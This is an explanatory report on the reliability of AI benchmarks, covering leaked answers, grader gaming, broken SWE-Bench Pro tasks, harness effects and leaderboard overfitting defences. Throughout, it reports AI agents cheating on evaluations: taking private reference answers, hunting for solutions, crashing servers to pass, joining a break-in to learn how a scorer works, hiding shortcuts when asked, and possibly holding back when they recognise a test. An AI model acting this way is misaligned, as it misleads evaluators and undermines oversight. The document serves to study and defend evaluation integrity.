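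Storing the answers privately doesn't protect them if the agent can access them. During development, *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace projects, gave agents an access token that also opened the private repository holding the reference answers. In a few cases, agents used the token to take the answers.

Removing the answers doesn't stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Gui had removed the answers by blocking the network and deleting later changes from the projects' history. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks, and some searched the machine outside the project folder.

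Some of this may not have been an attempt to cheat. Gui puts checking which software packages are installed in the most serious category, but one task was to fix a package's dependency on another package, and an engineer doing that task might reasonably check the same thing.

### The grading code as a target

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which NIST calls "grader gaming". NIST distinguishes this from "solution contamination", in which a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched records of its past evaluations for both. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the agent had found answers or walkthroughs online. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were at least 0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. Grader gaming was more common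 on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to exploit a particular software flaw. In 4.8% of runs, the agent passed by crashing the server instead.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They read the agents' written reasoning to find out why the agents had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents joined most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less often to find solutions to particular tasks.

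So organisers need to protect hidden grading code from the model taking the test as well as from its developer. Even if the code contains no answers, an agent that knows what the code checks can try to pass without doing the task. Organisers may also have to protect places outside the test where an agent might look for information about the scoring.

### What the countermeasures cost

The simplest countermeasure is to disconnect the agent from the internet. CAISI does this for coding tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. For cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit selected sites, because they had often used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Without that access, an agent may perform worse in the test than it would at work.

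Testing a search agent offline removes much of what the test is supposed to measure. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and copies of the test on Hugging Face explain only a small part of that difference. BrowseComp would make no sense offline because it tests how well agents find information on the web.

Evaluators can instead block particular sites, but they have to know which ones to block. Anthropic blocked a list of sites for HLE, had another model review every transcript (the record of what the agent did), and checked the flagged ones by hand. A better detection system later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A list of allowed sites is stricter. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues let the agent's machine connect only to the model. When they had left the network open, 5% of Claude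 Opus 5's runs contacted sites that host code.

Web access can also expose a closed test's questions. If an agent types a hidden question into a search engine, the search company receives the text, even if the page with the answer is blocked. A model's developer similarly receives the questions when organisers test the model over an API.

Moving the grader to a separate machine reduces realism less, since programmers usually submit their changes for another computer to test. The original SWE-bench Pro ran its tests on the machine the agent had been using. Dan and colleagues showed that a script that fixed nothing could pass by tampering with the program that runs the tests. They also found agents that had built fake versions of software they couldn't download. The new version copies only the agent's changes to the project onto a fresh machine and grades them there, so tampering elsewhere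 has no effect. This doesn't catch a fake component inside the submitted changes, which the researchers look for separately.

Evaluators can also write rules into the task, but a badly chosen rule makes the test less realistic. CAISI used to forbid agents on CVE-Bench from looking up more information about a vulnerability. Human researchers would often download the affected program's source code, so CAISI now permits that and bans only detailed analyses and ready-made attacks. Evaluators also need to use the same rules for their scores to be comparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned this only by reading their transcripts.

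Transcript review doesn't change the agent's environment, but it takes time and misses some leaks. On one set of medical questions, Wang and colleagues' automatic detector caught 83% of the explicit leaks when checked against human labels. CAISI's reviewing models did better when they had the intended solution for comparison, so organisers who want a good review may have to share the answers with more people and systems.

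Evaluators can't rely on an agent to tell them whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automatic monitor to look for prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tests, including searches for solutions and attempts to get answers from the evaluation software. Every model attempted such shortcuts, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI knows of no successful attempts in its published results, for which people review the transcripts by hand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked, described their shortcuts as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Reviewers therefore have to examine what the agent did, which gets harder as runs get longer.

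### When the model recognises the test

Even if no answer leaks, a model may work out that it is taking a test. In Gui's experiment, some models realised that they were in a benchmark and went on looking for the solution. A test score can predict ordinary behaviour only if the model acts in much the same way during the test and in ordinary use. A chatbot that recognises a test might check every drug interaction carefully, then skip the check when a patient asks a casual question.

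A model may recognise that it is being tested under any of the three protocols. Publishing a test makes it easier to recognise, but a model can also recognise a hidden test from its format or from an artificial-looking environment. In adversarial testing, a strange request can be a clue. Some measures against leakage may make a test easier to recognise, because a computer with no internet access and an edited project history looks less like a real workplace.

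If a model recognises a test, the result is less reliable as evidence of how the model will behave when nobody is testing it than as evidence of what it can do. A model that solves a hard problem without help has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failure is less informative, because a model that recognises the test could hold back. Anthropic ran some of its behavioural tests on Opus 4.6 while suppressing the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. This can show whether recognition changes the result, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

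## What does an open test allow that a hidden one does not?

An open test lets people who had no part in making it correct it, rerun models under other settings and dispute what the score measures. The organisers of a closed test can do these things too, but others need their permission. However, publishing a test makes it easier for the answers to leak.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from open-source projects. The model can't see the test scripts while it works, but anyone else can download them. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

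OpenAI then audited the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the test scripts and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the test. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

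As in SWE-bench Verified, most of the faults cause good work to fail, because the test scripts require something that the instructions omit or contradict. The remaining fault is a script that checks too little, so an unfinished fix can pass.

The estimate could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was probably better at finding tasks that reject good fixes than tasks that accept bad ones.

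OpenAI may also have had a motive for rejecting the test. Critics quoted in Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI turned against it just after being overtaken by a rival model, Grok 4.5. With an open test, the argument needn't end with that suspicion, because other people can examine the same tasks. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, had more reason to defend the test than OpenAI did, but they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the test. Of those repairs, 223 changed only the grading files, so the total doesn't mean that OpenAI missed half the faults.

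One of the repaired tasks asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name can't be read, the program should use the name of its folder. Two systems did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test script expected "Sample". No system had ever passed the task, but after the engineers added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

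Outsiders could not have found this fault in a hidden test. A developer would have seen only a failure or a slightly lower total score, and could not have told whether the model was weak or the question was bad. OpenAI's audit covers only the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which also has private ones.

### What broken tasks do to the scores

The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. So it passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score above 73% by the agents' count or 66% by the engineers'.

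Tasks with weak test scripts explain some of this. The engineers put about 69 tasks in that category and the agents about 30. Without them, the engineers' count leaves 180 tasks that tend to reject correct work, and the agents' count leaves 170. A programmer who always wrote a correct fix but never guessed an unstated detail would score about 75% or 77%, so the two reviews give similar ceilings despite their different counts of broken tasks. The best model scored above that ceiling, perhaps because it guessed some details from the surrounding code, because the reviewers were too harsh, or because it already knew the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

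Broken tasks also make small gaps between models hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of the tasks are broken and two models are equally good on the sound ones. If one model passes an extra 7% of the broken tasks, perhaps because it has memorized more of the original projects, it will lead by about two points overall.

Results on Dan and colleagues' repaired version suggest that flaws in the tasks had been holding scores down. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Some of the successes could be recall, because the original fixes were public before the developers trained these models. The test can't rank the top models at this level, and Dan and colleagues say small differences among them "are not capability differences". It still separates weaker models, whose scores go down to 87.2%.

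### The same questions under different settings

People who have the questions can also find out how much of a score comes from how someone ran the test, which is occasionally most of it. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, tested their model, Soofi S, on Minerva-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. Their harness stopped the model at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, so it often cut off a solution before the answer. Soofi S scored 9.8% with these settings and 79.4% without the stop rule and with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

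The wording of the prompt can affect scores too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment on 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which a model acts as a shop's customer-service agent. Changing only the prompting strategy lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 40%. The gap is four tasks, so part of it could be luck, but the lower-scoring strategy came last for all three models tested.

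Estimates of the harness's effect vary a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when a harness from its developer, xAI, replaced a public one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one model's scores spanned 27.4 points across five harnesses. In the paper's own tests, though, eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model produced scores within five points of each other. It also points out that researchers often compare harnesses without repeating a run, so they can't tell how much the score varies between identical runs.

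In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, the average scores of three identical runs differed by at most 0.4 points. Changing the harness moved the score by no more than 2.3 points for seven of the nine models, and by at most 5.3 points for the other two. Scores differed between models by up to 27 points.

Dan and colleagues ran three models under three public harnesses on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro:

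| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Kimi K3 is ahead of GLM-5.3 under two of the harnesses and behind it under Pi, though the gap under Pi is well within sampling error. Inkling, the weakest of the three, is the only one whose score depends much on the harness. Weaker models may be more sensitive to the harness in general, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models under seven harnesses and found that, on one measure of success, better models' scores varied less across harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.73). This pattern disappeared when success was measured by the share of tasks with full marks (+0.16).

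The harness seems to matter most when it prevents a model from finishing its work or when a developer has built the harness around its own model. Switching between competent public harnesses more typically changes a model's score by a few points, which is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard but not to make a weak model score like a strong one.

The number of attempts can matter more. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is

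$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a chatbot always gets half of the pharmacists' questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the others. With one attempt per question, it should score about 80%. If the pharmacists allow four attempts and count any success, its chance on each of the harder questions rises to 97% and its score rises to about 99%. A settings file for GPQA on Hugging Face also specifies four attempts per question but averages the results, which makes the score less noisy without raising it.

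Finally, two graders can mark the same answer differently. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, every correct fix had to edit a sample configuration file that the test scripts also edited. The old grader couldn't apply its edit on top of the model's, so it recorded a failure. Such clashes caused 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 before the grader's repair and none after it.

One response is to run every model the same way, as the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, does on the public tasks in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A uniform set-up removes differences in effort between developers, but it isn't neutral. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* argues that open models usually lose points under standard settings that don't match how they were trained. A common harness therefore measures something slightly different from each model's best harness,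 and an open test lets people try both.

### What someone needs to repeat a result

To repeat a result, someone needs the exact version of the questions and the full prompts, including any worked examples. They also need the harness and its settings: which tools and websites the model could use, how long it could work, how many tokens it could write and how much reasoning effort the evaluator requested. The evaluator has to publish the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and the grader. If the grader is another model, the evaluator also has to publish its version and prompt.

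This list also includes small rules, such as the one in Dan and colleagues' harness comparison that gave a run a second attempt if it reached the time limit or crashed without passing. The rule is reasonable and probably raised the scores a little, but nobody could have guessed it from the results.

Publishing what the models wrote also helps. The HELM team released its prompts and every model's individual outputs. Anyone who later finds an error in an answer key can mark the old outputs again without paying to rerun 30 models. Readers can also compare models question by question. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by two points overall. The two are tied on 591 tasks, and the gap comes from the 51 hardest, of which Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30. A buyer with routine work might reasonably choose the cheaper model, but couldn't tell that from the totals alone.

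Even with all this information, a second run won't match the first exactly. In *InfoOrgBench*'s identical runs, the score on a single task changed by 5.9 points on average, although these changes mostly cancelled out in the total. A repetition is successful if its result falls within the expected margin of error.

Closed models are a bigger obstacle. Outsiders reach them through an API, and the developer can change the model behind it, add instructions that users don't see or withdraw the model. Dated versions help until the developer retires them. Suppose someone reruns the pharmacists' open test on a commercial chatbot and gets 74% instead of the published 80%. The pharmacists may have made a mistake, the developer may have used an undisclosed prompt, or the chatbot may have changed since then. The outsider can't tell which from the open test alone. With an open-weight model, whose parameters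 anyone can download, the outsider can keep a copy and rule out a change in the model.

When a model is no longer available, people can still use its saved outputs to check that the answers deserved their marks, but they don't prove that the model produced those answers under the stated settings.

### How published training data exposed a leak

AI developers usually keep their training data secret, but the publicly funded German consortium that released the model Soofi S in July 2026 also published much of the data behind it. One of the published datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain rephrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, people reading the dataset noticed that it also contained rephrased questions from GPQA's test set, in English and German.

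Droste and colleagues confirmed the error and traced it to a label. GPQA has no practice questions, but its only set of questions, the test itself, is labelled "train" by default on Hugging Face. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it treated the test questions as practice material. The same error affected three other benchmarks, but the consortium did not use those to evaluate Soofi S.

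The team had tracked the model's scores during training and seen nothing odd. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. The model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval over the same period, so 11 points on GPQA looked like ordinary progress. Some of it may have been, but nobody knows how much came from the leaked questions, which were a tiny part of the training data.

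The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each benchmark against a list of approved training portions, which would have prevented the error. It also searches its training data for runs of words from its tests, but this search would probably have missed most of these rephrased and translated questions.

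Project members presented the discovery as evidence that openness works, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). This seems right, though readers needed access to both the training data and GPQA's questions. Had GPQA been a closed test, a rephrased question would have looked to them like any other science exercise. The consortium also used a hidden test to reassure readers. Ellamind, one of its partners, tested Soofi S on data it had withheld and reported that the results held up. Outsiders can't examine that test, and Ellamind helped to build the model.

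### An audit trail for every leaderboard

OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-Bench Pro, but not which tasks it had judged broken. Anyone who wants to recalculate a model's score without those tasks has to redo the audit or use someone else's. To prevent this, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Next to each score, the leaderboard should report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the test scripts require, what the organisers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also give a separate score for that part.

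Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests, which have become common in product announcements. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a test the company writes and grades itself, up from 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI benefits from a high score, but it disclosed nothing about what the test contains or who checked it.

One objection to publishing a test is that it becomes less reliable once it is online. Ganhotra accepts this for fixed tests, and cites a 2024 study in which models did much better on programming problems that resembled their training data than on problems that didn't. An audit trail could make a test lose reliability faster, because a list of unstated requirements contains what a model needs to pass the faulty tasks, and a developer could train on it by accident.

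Organisers can avoid that problem by repairing the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did, so that knowing the requirement no longer gives anyone an advantage. Organisers of a closed test could also publish the number and types of faults and the second score while keeping the tasks private, but readers would have to trust whoever did the audit.

The harm from publishing a test depends on where its questions came from. The fixes for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were already on the web, so hiding the benchmark's files would have protected fairly little, and opening them led to hundreds of repairs. The pharmacists' 500 questions, however, are new. The pharmacists can't take the answers back after posting them, and each later model's score on those questions will be harder to trust than the previous model's.

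## How does repeated submission wear out a hidden test?

Developers can learn what is in the pharmacists' secret answer key from the scores the pharmacists give them, even if nobody leaks the key.

A developer can work out the answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by uploading a list of answers, then changing one at a time and checking the score. If the score rises from 50.0% to 50.1%, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After 1,001 submissions, the developer has the whole answer key without needing to know anything about the subject.

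Organisers would probably notice someone doing this. Adaptive overfitting is a milder version that happens in ordinary development, when a team keeps every change that raises its score, including those that raise it only by chance. Researchers have developed a fair amount of theory on how bad it can get.

### Systems chosen before anyone sees a score

If a developer fixes one system before the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can move its score. The chance that the score on $n$ questions differs from the system's true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ systems, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this equal to an allowed chance of error $\delta$ and solving gives

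$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 4.3 percentage points for one system, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. It grows slowly because the number of systems, $k$, is inside a logarithm.

The problem is much worse for small tests. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles. By 2024, the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if the entrants had fixed all 10,000 systems in advance, the bound would be 25 points.

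The developers hadn't fixed their systems before seeing any scores, so the bound no longer applies. If a developer designs its 101st system after seeing 100 scores, its choice depends, through those scores, on the answer key. For the bound to hold, the list of $k$ systems would have to include every system the developer might have submitted, one for each sequence of scores it might have seen. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so there are $1{,}001^{100}$ such sequences. Using that number for $k$ gives a bound of 59 points, which is too loose to be useful.

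### A majority vote of coin tosses

A bound can overstate the risk, so it helps to have an attack that does real damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes one that needs no knowledge of the subject being tested.

A developer submits 100 lists of random answers to the 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best is about 54% by luck. The developer has not yet used the scores to choose answers, and the best score is about 4 points above 50%, within the 6.4 points that the bound allows.

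Next, the developer reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, which turns a 48% list into a 52% list. The 100 lists now average about 51.3%. For each question, the developer then submits the answer that most of the lists give. This 101st submission scores about 60%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because a majority vote of coin tosses would get half of any fresh questions right.

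The size of the gain follows from two averages. A random list's score has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and a normal variable lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. After the reversals, each list is therefore right on a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$ of the questions. On any one question, the right answer leads the wrong one by an average of $0.8k/\sqrt{n}$ votes, or 2.5 votes here. Chance moves that lead by about $\sqrt{k}$, or 10 votes. So the right answer's expected lead is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in general it is $0.8\sqrt{k/n}$ of one. When this ratio is small, a normal variable comes out positive with probability about $\tfrac{1}{2}$ plus 0.4 times the ratio, which gives

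$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

For $k = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gain is 10 points. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the gain, until $k$ gets close to $n$ and the gain levels off. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) simulated the attack on 1,000 questions, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

The majority vote also raises the score more per submission than changing one answer at a time. With 100 submissions, changing single answers reveals 100 answers, but the developer already had about half of them right, so the score rises only to 55%.

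Random lists of answers wouldn't work on the pharmacists' short-answer questions, because nearly every answer would be wrong. An attacker would have to start from real chatbots' answers instead.

### Submission limits, rounding and a final set

The obvious defence is to limit submissions. GLUE's limit of two a day allows 730 a year, enough for the attack to reach about 75% on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. SuperGLUE's limit of six a month allows 72 a year, enough for about 58%. The gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so an organiser has to cut submissions to a quarter to halve the gain. A team can also get around a limit by using several accounts, and a limit hinders honest work. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, object that limits and rounding both make it harder for participants to refine their models.

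Rounding stops the one-answer-at-a-time method, since a change of 0.1 points disappears when organisers report whole percentages. It barely affects the majority vote, which depends only on whether each list scored above or below 50%. Blum and Hardt prove that this attack still works when organisers round to the nearest $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.2 points here. By the same arithmetic as before, an attacker could still reach about 58% with 100 submissions if organisers rounded to the nearest five points, while an honest developer with a real two-point improvement might see no change in their score.

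Zheng shows that an attacker with two accounts can find every answer even if organisers hide the scores and publish only exact ranks. The attacker submits a random list of answers from account A, changes one answer and submits the result from account B. If B ranks higher, the change was right, and the attacker changes another answer and submits from A. Each correct change moves one account past the other, so the attacker can work through the whole test this way.

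A more reliable defence is to keep some questions for a final ranking and use them once. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the organisers have never reported accuracy. The Netflix Prize did this with half of its withheld ratings. Contestants' systems are fixed before the final scores come out, so the bound for fixed systems applies again. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 12,000 simulated labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard, the leaderboard score improved but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

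If the pharmacists split 1,000 questions evenly between the leaderboard and the final set, each has fewer questions, and the standard error of an 80% score rises from 1.3 points to 1.8. They also need a new final set for every round, since developers can use the published results to design their next systems. The running leaderboard is still as easy to overfit as before, so a team with a sound model may rank below one that has fitted its model to noise in the scores.

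### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse hidden questions many times. Its method, Thresholdout, compares a system's score on data the developer has with its score on the hidden data (the holdout), and reveals as little as possible about the holdout score.

Suppose the pharmacists publish a practice set drawn from the same population as the hidden test, and allow a difference of four points. They also give each developer a budget of, say, ten corrections. When a developer submits a system, the pharmacists do the following:

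1. They compute its scores on the practice set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than four points, give or take some random noise, they report the practice score. The developer learns only that its own estimate was about right.
3. If the difference is larger, they report the hidden score with random noise added and take one correction off the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, they stop answering.

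The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data. Hardt explains in *The reusable holdout* (2015) that no single data point should have much influence on the result. If swapping one hidden question for another would hardly change what the developer sees, the developer can't learn much about that question and so can't fit a system to it.

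Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random features and a random label. A simulated analyst picked features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment with 20 useful features, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

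In theory, the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the proof would need more than eight million hidden questions to guarantee an error under four points for 100 submissions with a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, so their good result is evidence about the one analyst they simulated and doesn't guarantee protection against every analyst.

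Another difficulty is specific to language models. The theorem allows the developer's own estimate to come from any source, including a public practice set, but practice questions leak into training data. A model that had memorised them would score far better on the practice set than on the hidden test, and each such submission would use up part of the budget.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, and Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, takes advantage of this. The organiser picks a step size $\eta$, such as two points, and keeps one displayed score for each team. When a new submission beats the displayed score by more than $\eta$, the organiser shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, the old score stays up, and the team learns only that its submission didn't beat that score by more than $\eta$.

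The majority vote gains little from this. Each record is harder to beat than the last, so 100 random lists set only a handful of records, and the attacker has few useful lists to combine.

The guarantee comes from counting histories again. The displayed score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a team's whole history consists of when those rises happened and what the organiser showed. With a ten-point step and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's count allows at most about $2^{144}$ histories, compared with $2^{997}$ when the organiser reports every score exactly. A smaller step makes the display more precise but allows more histories. At the best balance, the displayed score is, with high probability, within

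$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

of the best true accuracy that the team has submitted so far, where the $O$ hides a constant factor.

The worst-case error bound again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, which is the main attraction. But because of the cube root, halving the bound takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times for systems fixed in advance. The bound is also too loose to use for a test of ordinary size. With 1,000 questions, a ten-point step and 100 submissions, it is about 33 points, though it rises only to about 38 points for 10,000 submissions.

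The Ladder's guarantee assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population and that the score is an average of marks on individual questions. It also assumes that developers learn about the test only through the displayed scores, so it doesn't protect against leakage. Finally, it assumes one account per team. Zheng extends the proof to $M$ accounts and finds that the error can grow with the cube root of $M$. A team that opens a new account for every submission sees a score each time, which makes the Ladder no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the algorithm for each rank instead of each team, which doesn't depend on who owns which account.

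The Ladder may do little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest, the rankings hardly changed.

#### Attacks and repairs

That version, the parameter-free Ladder, requires a submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between the two, so the organiser doesn't have to choose a step. In Zheng's attack on it, the attacker answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, then swaps one "yes" with one "no" in each new submission. Each new list is nearly identical to the previous best, so the standard error of the difference is tiny. A swap that corrects two answers raises the score by $2/n$, while the required margin is only about $1.4/n$, so every such swap shows up on the leaderboard.

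A fixed step prevents this, but *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that works against fixed steps too. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions gets them wrong on purpose at first, then gets a few more right with each submission. This raises the total score enough for random guesses on the other questions to keep setting records, so the attacker keeps getting feedback.

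Hardt's repair, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the displayed score. This reduces the error from roughly $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many questions instead of eight. Hardt also proves that no leaderboard that shows scores close to the real ones can beat $n^{-1/3}$, so doing better requires some distortion. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly neutralised the majority vote. On 1,000 questions that is 9.5 points, which is larger than most gaps anyone would want to measure. The method is more attractive with 100,000 questions, where the noise is under one point.

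Small tests are also vulnerable to attackers who build a model from leaderboard feedback. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated a medical contest with 120 patients, split into training, leaderboard and final sets, and 1,000 measurements that had no real connection to the outcome. Their attacker submits one simple model per measurement and keeps the last one that improved the displayed score. It then tries adding each remaining measurement to that model, again keeps the last one that improved the score, and repeats. After ten rounds, the error on the Ladder's leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, when the true error should have been about 1, the same as always predicting the average. The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions, so a submission limit would stop it. For organisers who don't want a limit, Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose showing an average over random resamplings of the leaderboard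 data, which blurs the score much as added noise does.

The organiser can also withhold scores and say only whether a submission beat the team's previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried this on Claude-based agents that do machine-learning research, with a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements. For a test with 5,000 examples, counting the possible patterns of yes and no answers gives a bound on overfitting of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, which is small enough to be useful. On the five classification tasks, where the bound applies, scores on the reused examples differed from scores on fresh ones by at most 1.9 points.

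On all eight datasets, agents that got one bit of feedback per submission did at least as well as agents that saw the full score, which I find more relevant for organisers than the bound. However, the agents weren't trying to cheat, and a leaderboard that shows no scores is of limited interest to the public.

### Leaderboards with several ways to win

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. This might help explain why studies of Kaggle contests and ImageNet have found less overfitting than the worst case allows. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that this explanation depends on having a single "best".

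Language-model leaderboards often report several scores and let readers weigh them as they like. Suppose system A gets 90% on accuracy and 10% on safety, B gets 60% on both, and C gets 10% on accuracy and 90% on safety. A is best on accuracy, C is best on safety, and B is best if the two count equally. If the leaderboard ranked systems only by the plain average and they arrived in the order A, B, C, then A and B would set records but C would not. When readers can choose the weights, all three set records whatever order they arrive in, and developers learn something more about the hidden answers from each record.

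Allouah and Duchi ask how many questions a test needs to track the best score accurately under every weighting of the criteria, whatever developers do. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions grows with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions, as it does for the Ladder. It also grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling of order $\sqrt{k}$, which it reaches with only about $\log k$ criteria. At the ceiling, an organiser who expects 100 times as many submissions needs ten times as many questions. Showing only which system won, without scores, doesn't avoid this growth.

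The theorem leaves the constants open, so it doesn't show whether a real benchmark with five or ten tasks is vulnerable. To test this, Allouah and Duchi used stored results to simulate attacks on four language-model benchmarks. They picked two existing models and made each submission by tossing a coin for every question to decide which model's answer to use. They made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others, then combined the promising ones by majority vote.

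The study compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The score gap below is the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the largest difference during a trial between the best displayed score and the best score on held-out questions. A false win is a trial in which the final submission ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

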